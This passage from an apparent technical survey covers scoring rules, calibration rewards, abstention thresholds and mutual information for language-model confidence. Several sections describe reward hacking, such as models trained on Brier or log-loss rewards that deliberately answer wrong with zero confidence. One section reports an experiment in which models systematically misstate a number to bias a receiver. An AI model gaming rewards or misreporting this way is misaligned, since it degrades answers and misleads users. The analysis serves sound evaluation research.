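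A model can also give deliberately wrong answers to only some questions, which is harder to notice. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, on which the model's best answer has a 90% chance of being correct, and 50 hard ones, on which it has a 50% chance. The model can give its best answer to every question and state the right confidence, or it can deliberately answer the hard questions wrong and state a confidence of 0 for them.

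| Measure | Best answers throughout | Deliberate errors on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 45% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.045 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Brier skill score | 0.19 | 0.82 |

The deliberate errors raise even the skill score, which corrects for the base rate, because they make the model's outcomes easier to predict.

This matters most when developers use a score to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a program samples answers from the model, gives each one a number called the reward, and adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with only the Brier score or log loss as the reward. The model's accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on all four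 datasets. By the end of training, it sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

### One point for a correct answer

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. If $y$ is the outcome and $c$ the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

Let $p$ be the chance that the chosen answer is correct. The expected Brier penalty is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as before, so the expected reward is

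$$p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

Whichever answer the model gives, it maximizes its expected reward by stating $c=p$, which makes the last term zero. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. If one answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another has a 30% chance, their expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.09, while a deliberate error has an expected reward of 0. Claiming certainty in the first answer would lower its expected reward to 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20.

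Averaged over a test, this reward equals accuracy minus the Brier score, so an evaluator can also use it as a measure. In the example with easy and hard questions, the average is 0.53 for the model that always gives its best answer and 0.405 for the one that makes deliberate errors.

If the Brier penalty counts twice as much as correctness, the expected reward with honest confidence is $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$. This is negative when $p$ is below 0.5, so a model whose best answer is more likely wrong than right gets a higher expected reward by deliberately answering incorrectly.

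Log loss has the same defect at its ordinary weight. With natural logarithms, a correct answer earns $1 + \ln c$ and a wrong one earns $\ln(1-c)$. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.6$, the honest answer has an expected score of −0.073, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 scores exactly 0. The honest answer has the higher expected score only when $p$ is above about 0.648. Measuring log loss in bits makes the penalty 1.44 times as large and raises this cut-off to about 0.77.

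A larger reward for correctness shrinks the problem but can't remove it. Suppose a correct answer earns $\lambda$ points, and $S$ is a proper score where lower is better. A slightly likelier answer raises the expected reward for correctness at a rate of $\lambda$, while the expected penalty changes at a rate of $S(p,1)-S(p,0)$. The model therefore always prefers the likelier answer if

$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p$$

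For the Brier score, the left side is $1-2p$, which is never more than 1. For log loss, it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. In practice, a developer can come close enough to meeting the condition by giving log loss less weight. Tan and colleagues cut its weight to about 19%, so that the condition fails only for answers with less than a 1 in 203 chance of being correct. Accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained only to be correct.

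They also tested the flawed versions on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed two of the supplied paragraphs at random, so that some questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them. These are the accuracies after training:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
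| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty reduced the number of correct answers by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, as the theory predicts. But a flawed reward doesn't always have this effect. On hard problems from the maths set Big-Math, the doubled penalty left accuracy almost unchanged, at 31.9% against 32.3%. On another maths set, DeepMath, it reduced accuracy to almost zero. Tan and colleagues leave open why the results differ.

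### Results on HotpotQA and other tests

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. In a third of them both relevant paragraphs were present, in a third one was missing, and in a third both were missing. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence. They compared it with the same model trained only for correctness, and with a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge that model's answers:

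| System | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Trained for correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Trained for correctness, with separate judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Trained with calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The model trained for correctness got 37% of its answers wrong. Its Brier score and ECE were both 0.37, the same as if it had been 100% confident in every answer. The calibration reward nearly eliminated this overconfidence and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

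Most of the drop in the Brier score, from 0.37 to 0.21, amounts to learning the base rate. At 62.1% accuracy, a model that always stated 62.1% confidence would score 0.621 × 0.379, or about 0.235. The skill score against that constant forecast is only about 0.11, though the AUROC of 0.69 shows that the model did learn to distinguish some of its right answers from its wrong ones. The probability of the answer's tokens ranked answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its ECE was 0.36 because the model had usually already chosen its answer in its reasoning.

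The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, the calibrated model's ECE rose only to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the model trained for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Damani and colleagues also tested the models on six other datasets, covering trivia, science, common sense and maths. The calibration reward gave an average ECE of 0.21, against 0.46 after training for correctness and 0.40 before training. Its average Brier score was also 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 from always stating 50% confidence. It may not beat the score from always stating the model's average accuracy on each dataset, since that accuracy probably varies a lot between school maths and obscure trivia.

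Training on maths problems instead gave results that transferred less well. ECE on maths fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy, but the average Brier score on five other datasets was 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by stating 50% every time. The new reward still helped a lot, since the model trained for correctness scored 0.49 on those datasets.

### Confidence in the reasoning

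Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the maths training with more test sets in *RL-ARC* and found a larger loss of accuracy. With the same Qwen model, accuracy was 54.8% with the calibration reward and 56.9% with training on correctness alone. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 52.1% and 59.5%. The expected reward is highest for the most likely answer in both cases, so the loss must come from the training process, not the incentive.

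One proposal is to ask the model for a second number, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. If the answer is correct, the model gets an extra penalty for the squared difference between the two confidences. If the answer is wrong, it gets a penalty for the square of its confidence in the reasoning. This method recovered most of the lost accuracy, which reached 56.5% with Qwen and 56.7% with Llama. On other subjects, it lowered ECE from 0.20 to 0.16 and from 0.28 to 0.19.

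However, the new reward isn't proper. Suppose both extra penalties have a weight of 1 and the answer has a 50% chance of being correct. The expected penalty is then lowest if the model states 40% for the answer and 20% for the reasoning. Lowering confidence helps a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar subjects, which may explain some of the improvement, but it would make a calibrated model underconfident. Even with this effect, the three models Lee and Lee tested had average Brier scores between 0.23 and 0.26 on other subjects, close to the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50%.

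### Several answers with probabilities

A single answer with a single confidence leaves out what else the model considered possible. A doctor might want to know that a patient probably has tuberculosis but could have pneumonia. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to list three different answers and give each one a probability. If $y_i$ and $c_i$ are the outcome and confidence of answer $i$, and there are $K$ answers, the reward is

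$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

This is the same as the original calibration reward when the model gives one answer. If it gives three, it can't avoid the penalty by giving up on a question, because each correct answer still earns a full point.

On medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, the list contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 when the researchers sampled three answers from the single-answer version. But the first answer on the list was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer version. The confidences for that first answer were almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01, but they barely distinguished correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. Their Brier score was 0.24, and a constant forecast of 43% would get 0.245.

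On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, listing several answers made calibration worse. The first answer had an ECE of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer version. Puri and colleagues trace this to the model making its three probabilities add up to 1. The list contained the correct answer only 27% of the time, so the probabilities should have added up to about 0.27 on average. The reward penalises this error, but the model rarely produced any other total during training, so training did little to correct it.

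### Declining below a threshold

Someone who wants a model to stay silent when it is unsure doesn't need to ask for a probability at all. In *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI proposes giving the model a confidence threshold $t$ along with each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's best answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

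$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above $t$, so the model should answer exactly when its confidence exceeds the threshold. A deliberate error loses points if $t$ is above 0.

With $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper mistakenly lists a penalty of 2, which corresponds to a threshold of 2/3.) On the earlier test, the model has 90% accuracy on 50 easy questions and 50% on 50 hard ones. Answering only the easy ones gives 45 right and 5 wrong, for an expected score of 45 − 15 = 30. Answering everything gives 70 right and 30 wrong, for an expected score of 70 − 90 = −20. With $t = 0$, wrong answers have no penalty, so answering everything scores higher, with 70 points compared with 45.

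Other tests have penalised errors, including some versions of the American SAT. OpenAI's main addition is to state the threshold in the instructions. A single model can then adjust how often it declines to answer and be best under every penalty. When the penalty is hidden, a model that declines often will do better under some penalties and one that rarely declines will do better under others. OpenAI also wants thresholds added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

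### Averaging over thresholds

Schervish's theorem, that a proper score is a weighted total over decision thresholds, has a counterpart here: the calibration reward is a weighted average of threshold scores. A model that states a confidence $c$ has in effect said that it would answer at every threshold below $c$ and decline at every threshold above it. An evaluator can therefore compute its score at every threshold and average them. If $w(t)$ is the weight on threshold $t$, the averages for a correct and a wrong answer are

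$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

The model gets the highest expected score by reporting $c = p$, because it then answers at every threshold below $p$, where answering scores better on average than declining, and at none above it. This weighted average over thresholds is proper if no weight is negative and strictly proper if every weight is positive. It also rewards giving the answer most likely to be correct, because a higher $p$ raises the expected score at every threshold where the model answers. Tan and colleagues prove both properties.

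With the weights $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, the integrals give

$$f(c) = 2c - c^2 = 1-(1-c)^2, \qquad g(c) = -c^2$$

These are the rewards that Damani and colleagues use. Accuracy minus the Brier score is therefore the average score a model would get from readers with different thresholds, if each reader gives one point for a correct answer. This average puts half its weight on thresholds below 0.29 and only 1% on thresholds above 0.9, so someone who needs near-certainty should score the model at their own threshold instead.

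Equal weights give $f(c) = c$ and $g(c) = c + \ln(1-c)$. This reward puts more weight on high thresholds, and its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. The reward is proper, so it has the right incentives in theory, but it was hard to learn from. When Tan and colleagues used it on DeepMath, accuracy on the easy problems was 33%, compared with 53% for training on correctness alone.

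### Training one model for every threshold

Training a model to obey a stated threshold proved difficult. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attempt in which each training prompt included a question and a randomly chosen threshold. The trained model declined about equally often whatever the threshold, and it declined too often even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

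*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the training method, GRPO, scales rewards. GRPO samples several responses to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the results by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose half the responses to a question are wrong and half decline to answer. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the rewards are −1 and 0, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the results are −1 and 1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the results are again −1 and 1. The division cancels the effect of the penalty, which is the main signal that distinguishes one threshold from another. The penalty still has an effect only if the same question produces correct answers, wrong answers and refusals,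 which was rare.

He and colleagues left out the division. The penalties at high thresholds were then so large that they destabilised training, so the researchers gradually scaled down the rewards at those thresholds. Multiplying all the rewards at one threshold by the same positive number doesn't change when it is best to answer.

With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did decline more questions as the threshold rose. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the share it declined rose from about 19% at a threshold of 0.1 to 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, so a user who asked for 90% would still get almost twice as many errors as they had agreed to.

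A model can also meet the target without following the threshold. He and colleagues define success as an accuracy of at least $t$ among the answered questions. In the test with 50 easy and 50 hard questions, answering everything gives 70% accuracy, which meets a target of 0.6 even though the answers to the hard questions have only a 50% chance of being correct. A stricter check would measure accuracy on the questions that the model answers at one threshold but declines at the next. Of the answers it gives at 0.6 but not at 0.7, between 60% and 70% should be correct.

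### The threshold in a current benchmark

The net score of AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, runs from −100 to 100:

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore fixed at 1. A penalty of $\lambda$ implies a threshold of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so the threshold is 0.5, and a model gains by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

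When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than correct ones. On the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the highest net scores are 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. This is roughly how the same answers would score with other penalties:

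| Threshold | Penalty | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −130 | 18 |

Fable scores higher only for readers with a threshold below about 0.35. The comparison is somewhat unfair at the higher thresholds, because a model told about a penalty of 9 might decline more often.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, including refusals. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%. The rate is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose one model gets 90 questions right and 5 wrong and declines 5, while another gets 10 right and 9 wrong and declines 81. Their hallucination rates are 50% and 10%, but 95% of the first model's answers are correct, compared with 53% of the second's.

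The hallucination rate also affects the company's more prominent ranking, its overall Intelligence Index. Raschka's *aa intelligence index* reports that version 5.0 gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. If the index simply adds the two, learning a new fact can lower a model's score. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong and declines 10. It gets 6.8 points for accuracy and 5 × (1 − 22/32) ≈ 1.56 for not hallucinating, or 8.36 in total. If it then answers one of the declined questions correctly, it gets 6.9 and 5 × (1 − 22/31) ≈ 1.45, or 8.35 in total, even though its net score rises by one point.

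## Mutual information between outputs and reality

Mutual information measures how much knowing a model's output reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The output can be a percentage, a word such as "probably" or a whole paragraph. Calibration error and proper scores, by contrast, treat the model's stated confidence as a literal probability.

Researchers also calculate mutual information between other pairs of variables. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues calculated it between a model's first and second answers, and *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) uses the mutual information between a model's inputs and outputs to choose among prompts. Neither calculation involves the facts, whereas the second variable here is always an outcome or another fact that someone has checked.

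### Computing it for the four systems

If $X$ is the output and $Y$ the outcome, their mutual information is

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the outcome before a reader sees the output, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average entropy that remains afterwards. Half of the 1,000 example claims are true, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. When Calibrated outputs 0.9, the claim is in group A, where 90% of the claims are true, so the remaining entropy is 0.469 bits. The remaining entropy is the same when Calibrated outputs 0.1, so $H(Y \mid X)$ is also 0.469 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per claim.

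Constant outputs 0.5 every time, so its output doesn't change the reader's uncertainty and its mutual information is 0. Overconfident and Inverted output different numbers from Calibrated, but a reader can use those numbers to tell the two groups apart just as well, so their mutual information is also 0.531 bits.

An equivalent formula breaks the total down by claim:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

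For a true claim in group A, the output raises the probability of the actual outcome from 0.5 to 0.9, which adds $\log_2 1.8 \approx 0.848$ bits. For a false claim in group A, it lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.1, which subtracts 2.322 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531 bits. This average is never negative, even though a single output can mislead.

### The log-loss identity

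Take a group of claims with confidence $c$, of which a share $\bar y$ are true. The group's average log loss is

$$-\bar y\log_2 c - (1-\bar y)\log_2(1-c)$$

Let $h(\bar y)$ be the entropy of the outcomes in the group. Adding and subtracting it splits the loss into $h(\bar y) + D(\bar y \,\|\, c)$, where

$$D(\bar y \,\|\, c) = \bar y\log_2\frac{\bar y}{c} + (1-\bar y)\log_2\frac{1-\bar y}{1-c}$$

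This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the stated confidence from the observed frequency. It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. The average of $h(\bar y)$ over all the groups is the entropy that remains once a reader has seen the confidence, which is $H(Y) - I(C;Y)$, where $C$ is the confidence. Therefore

$$\text{log loss} = H(Y) - I(C;Y) + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,D(\bar y_k \,\|\, c_k)$$

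| System | Entropy of outcome | Mutual information | Calibration penalty | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Calibrated | 1 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Overconfident | 1 | 0.531 | 0.208 | 0.677 |
| Inverted | 1 | 0.531 | 2.536 | 3.005 |

This identity connects the three families of measures, because log loss is a proper score and the penalty is a calibration error. It is Bröcker's general decomposition applied to log loss, with mutual information as the resolution. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023) call the penalty the Kullback–Leibler calibration error in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*. Unlike ECE, it can give different weights to gaps of the same size. Saying 0.99 when 90% of the claims are true adds 0.208 bits to the average log loss, while saying 0.59 when 50% are true adds only 0.024 bits, although the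 gap is 0.09 in both cases.

The bits can be read as message lengths. Suppose one person knows all 1,000 outcomes and has to send them to another who has seen only the forecasts. An efficient code gives short codewords to likely outcomes, and an outcome with probability $r$ takes about $-\log_2 r$ bits. The message takes 1,000 bits without forecasts and 469 with Calibrated's. A code based on Overconfident's forecasts takes 677 bits, and one based on Inverted's takes 3,005, three times as many as with no forecasts. But if both people know how often each of Inverted's numbers is right, they can design a code that takes only 469 bits. Mutual information is how much the best possible code shortens the message, and the calibration penalty is how much using the wrong probabilities lengthens it.

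As with the Brier score, recalibration can remove the penalty but can't add information. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found that the penalty and the rest of the loss were lowest at different times during training, so stopping when the total loss is lowest minimises neither. They instead stopped training when the loss after recalibration was lowest, then recalibrated the finished model. This usually lowered the final loss on image classification and larger tabular datasets, but results on small datasets were noisier.

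### The case for mutual information

Mutual information doesn't require stated probabilities. If a model writes "almost certainly" for every claim in group A and "I doubt it" for every claim in group B, the mutual information is 0.531 bits. To calculate ECE or a Brier score, an evaluator would first have to decide what percentage each phrase stands for.

Mutual information also rewards a model for distinguishing between claims. A model that gives the base rate for every claim scores zero, whatever the base rate is. The specialist who knew the answers to 600 of the 1,000 claims, and said 0.5 for the other 400, scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 bits.

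The third advantage is that rewording an output can't raise its mutual information with the facts. Suppose someone turns an output $X$ into a new output $X'$ without consulting the facts. The new version might be a paraphrase, a summary, a translation or the same text with a boast at the end. The data-processing inequality states that

$$I(X';Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

The proof compares a reader who has only $X'$, a reader who has only $X$, and a reader who has both. The reader with both knows at least as much about $Y$ as the reader with only $X'$. The reader with both also knows no more about $Y$ than the reader with only $X$, because $X'$ comes from $X$ and perhaps some random choices that have nothing to do with $Y$. So the reader with only $X'$ can't know more about $Y$ than the reader with only $X$.

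But rewording can destroy information. Swapping Calibrated's two numbers on a random tenth of the claims means that only 82% of the claims at 0.9 are true, and mutual information falls from 0.531 to 0.32 bits. A reversible change, such as replacing 0.9 with 0.99 throughout, doesn't affect mutual information.

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this inequality to argue for scoring texts by the information they share with a reference answer. Xu and colleagues altered texts without adding relevant content, for example by rephrasing them, appending empty sentences or making every opinion more extreme. When language models acted as judges, these changes raised scores significantly in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, depending on the model. The changes never significantly raised scores on two information-based metrics, but they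 did in 7 tests on a third. The inequality applies to exact mutual information, which these metrics only estimate. Xu and colleagues show that if the average score is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true information, an alteration can raise it by up to $2\varepsilon$.

*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) proves that the resolution part of every strictly proper score also cannot improve without new information. Recalibration alone can still improve the full score.

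### Information about the answer, not the mark

When a model chooses its own answers, its choices affect the marks, so it can again score higher by making deliberate errors. In the earlier test, the model's best answers had a 90% chance of being correct on the easy half of the questions and a 50% chance on the hard half. If it always gives those answers with the right confidence, the mutual information between its confidence and the mark is 0.15 bits per question. If it instead gives nonsense answers to the hard questions and states a confidence of 0 in those answers, the mutual information rises to 0.76 bits per question.

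The remedy is to let $Y$ be the correct answer, which the model can't change. Suppose each question has four equally likely options, so a reader starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, and the model's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. An honest answer reduces this uncertainty by 1.37 bits on an easy question and 0.21 bits on a hard one, for an average of 0.79 bits. If the model answers the hard questions with nonsense, those answers give the reader no information about the correct option, and the average falls to 0.69 bits.

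Mutual information also gives wrong answers some credit when they are informative. On yes/no questions, a reader who knows that a model's answers are always wrong can work out the right ones, so each answer provides a full bit of information.

### A reader who knows the code

Inverted has the same mutual information as Calibrated, even though its log loss is more than six times as high. Replacing outputs one-to-one never changes mutual information, because a reader who knows about the replacement can undo it. Mutual information therefore measures how much an ideal reader, who has learned from a long track record what each output means, can learn from the outputs. It is a poor guide to how well informed someone would be if they took the statements at face value.

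*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model sees a random number between 0 and 1 and sends one message about it to a receiver. The receiver wants to guess the number, but the model's instructions give it a higher payoff if the guess is too high by a certain amount, called the bias. Game theory predicts that the model will reveal only a range containing the number, and that the ranges will widen as the bias grows.

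The models instead tended to state the number plus the bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their messages were within 0.002 of that sum. Nearly every message was therefore false, but a receiver who knew the habit could subtract the bias and recover the number. Hasani Balyani and colleagues divided the mutual information by the entropy of the number, which they sorted into 20 bins, so that 1 means full revelation:

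| Bias | Predicted by theory | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

These scores exclude an eighth model, which often ignored the required format. They are high for messages that exaggerate so consistently. They reasonably measure what an experienced receiver could learn, but they would be badly misleading as a measure of whether the statements are true.

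### Signals that nobody asserted

A model's text can also carry information that the model doesn't state. Suppose a model writes "there is a 50% chance that this is true" about every claim, but writes longer explanations for the claims in group B. The stated confidence has no mutual information with the outcome. The whole text has 0.531 bits because its length identifies the group, even though the model has asserted nothing useful about any of the claims.

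An evaluator has to specify what counts as the output. Using only the stated confidence excludes length, spelling and tone, but also hedges in the surrounding text. Using the whole text includes all of these, and by the data-processing inequality the mutual information is at least as high. The difference is the information a reader would miss by looking only at the stated confidence. It could come from a useful warning sign or an accident of style, and the number of bits alone can't show which.

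### The test set and what readers already know

Mutual information can't exceed $H(Y)$, because an output can't remove more uncertainty about $Y$ than there was to begin with. If 99% of the claims in a test are true, even a perfect forecaster gets only 0.08 bits per claim. Similarly, if $Y$ records whether each of a model's answers is correct, a model that is nearly always right can look uninformative because $Y$ hardly varies.

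Dividing by $H(Y)$ puts the results of every test on a scale from 0 to 1 but doesn't make them fully comparable. Calibrated gives its higher number to 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. If a forecaster did the same on a test where 95% of the claims are true, its AUROC would still be 0.9, but its mutual information would be 0.115 bits instead of 0.531, or 40% of the available entropy instead of 53%.

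The result also depends on what the reader already knows. In the earlier test where 95% of the geography answers and 65% of the medical answers were correct, a model that recognises only the topic gets 0.11 bits. A reader who can see the topic learns nothing from it. If $Z$ is what the reader already knows, the appropriate measure is the conditional mutual information,

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X, Z)$$

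which is 0 for this model when $Z$ is the topic.

### Bits and stakes

Mutual information depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't measure how much an answer matters to the person using it. Learning whether a mushroom is poisonous provides 1 bit if yes and no are equally likely. Under the same condition, learning whether a composer was born on an even-numbered day also provides 1 bit, even though it doesn't matter to someone about to eat the mushroom.

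Decision theory handles this with the value of information, which is how much seeing an output improves the best expected payoff. If $u(a,y)$ is the payoff of action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, the value is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,Y) \mid X\big]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,Y)\big]$$

The first term is the expected payoff of someone who chooses the best action after seeing each output, and the second is the expected payoff of someone who chooses without seeing it. An output that never changes the best action has no value, however many bits it carries. For example, Calibrated had no value for the reader who lost 19 points by relying on a false claim.

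In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that source A is at least as useful as source B to every decision-maker if and only if A is sufficient for B in Bröcker's sense. This means that someone could imitate B by adding random noise to A.

Many pairs of sources have no such order. For example, the specialist has higher mutual information than Calibrated, at 0.6 bits against 0.531, but which of them is more useful to a reader depends on how much that reader loses by relying on a false claim.

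Mutual information ranks such pairs by averaging over decisions, with the weights that Schervish's theorem gives for log loss. If $V(q)$ is the value of the output for the decision with threshold $q$, using the same losses as in that theorem, then, in nats,

$$I(X;Y) = \int_0^1 \frac{V(q)}{q(1-q)}\,dq$$

The resolution part of the Brier score is $2\int_0^1 V(q)\,dq$. For Calibrated, the mutual information is 0.368 nats (0.531 bits) and the resolution is 0.16. Mutual information is a reasonable summary when nobody knows what readers will do with the outputs, especially if some need near-certainty. An evaluator who knows the decision and its stakes should calculate $V$ for that decision instead.

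### Usable information

The ideal reader of mutual information can decode anything. If someone encrypts a true statement, the result has the same mutual information with the facts as the original, although nobody without the key can learn anything from it. Usable information, or $\mathcal V$-information, limits the reader to a chosen set of decoding rules $\mathcal V$. A rule $g$ turns each output into a probability, and $L(g)$ is the average log loss of those probabilities. If the set includes every rule that ignores the output and always gives the same probability, then

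$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H(Y) - \min_{g \in \mathcal V} L(g)$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If the reader can only rescale the stated confidences without reversing their order, Calibrated and Overconfident still get 0.531 bits, but Inverted gets 0, just as it had no resolution after isotonic regression.

The data-processing inequality no longer holds when the reader is limited. Decrypting a message, for example, adds no facts, but it raises usable information from nothing to the full amount. This is desirable if a clearer explanation should score higher than an obscure one, but it also lets a writer raise the score by adapting the style to the decoder.

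Estimates of ordinary mutual information have a similar weakness, because they depend on a decoder, and a poor one makes informative outputs look uninformative. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found this twice in their experiment. Most of the messages were bare numbers, and a decoder that used only embeddings (lists of numbers meant to capture a text's meaning) couldn't recover their values. As a result, messages that revealed almost everything looked nearly uninformative.

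The second failure was harder to notice. In one version of the experiment, the instructions included the number of ranges the theory predicts. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the theoretical ranges correctly in 80% of its 200 messages, but the planned analysis scored it at only 0.17, against the theory's 0.53. The decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line. Some messages gave the ends of a range, such as 0.51 and 0.74, while others said "Interval 7", so the decoder treated 0.51 and 7 as points on the same scale. A decoder that recognised the different formats raised the score to 0.54. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that evaluators should always also check the messages directly, without a fitted decoder.

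### How information limits AUROC

Mutual information also limits how well a confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, prove that if a share $p$ of the answers are correct and $I$ is the mutual information between score and correctness in nats,

$$\left|\mathrm{AUROC} - \tfrac12\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2p(1-p)}}$$

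With $I = 0.01$ and $p = 0.5$, the right side is $\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.14$, so AUROC must lie between 0.36 and 0.64.

The proof uses the total variation distance $\delta$ between the scores of correct and incorrect answers, which is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups whose scores fall in any one set. For Calibrated, $\delta$ is 0.8, because 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones get the score 0.9. By Pinsker's inequality, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is at least twice the square of their total variation distance. Applying this to correct and incorrect answers separately, each compared with all answers together, gives $I \ge 2p(1-p)\delta^2$. The bound follows because AUROC can't differ from 0.5 by more than $\delta$. The proof assumes that no two scores are equal, but breaking ties at random can't add information, so the bound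 also holds when ties count as half.

The bound is useful only for scores that carry little information. At $p = 0.5$, it allows any AUROC once $I$ reaches 0.125 nats, and Calibrated has 0.368. The bound can also be loose when $I$ is small. If a forecaster sorts claims into two equal groups, with 57% true in one and 43% in the other, the scores carry about 0.01 nats of information. Their AUROC is 0.57, well below the 0.64 that the bound allows.

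Low mutual information forces AUROC close to 0.5, but an AUROC of 0.5 doesn't imply low mutual information. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.5 to every true claim, 0 to half of the false claims and 1 to the other half. Its AUROC is 0.5, but a reader who knows this pattern can identify every true claim.

Measuring such small amounts of information requires a test with many claims, because small samples inflate the estimate. For the earlier forecaster who assigned ten confidence levels to 100 claims at random, the estimated mutual information will average about 0.05 nats, although the true value is zero. This bias is about $(K-1)/2n$ nats for $K$ groups and $n$ claims, so reducing it to 0.01 nats with ten groups takes about 450 claims.

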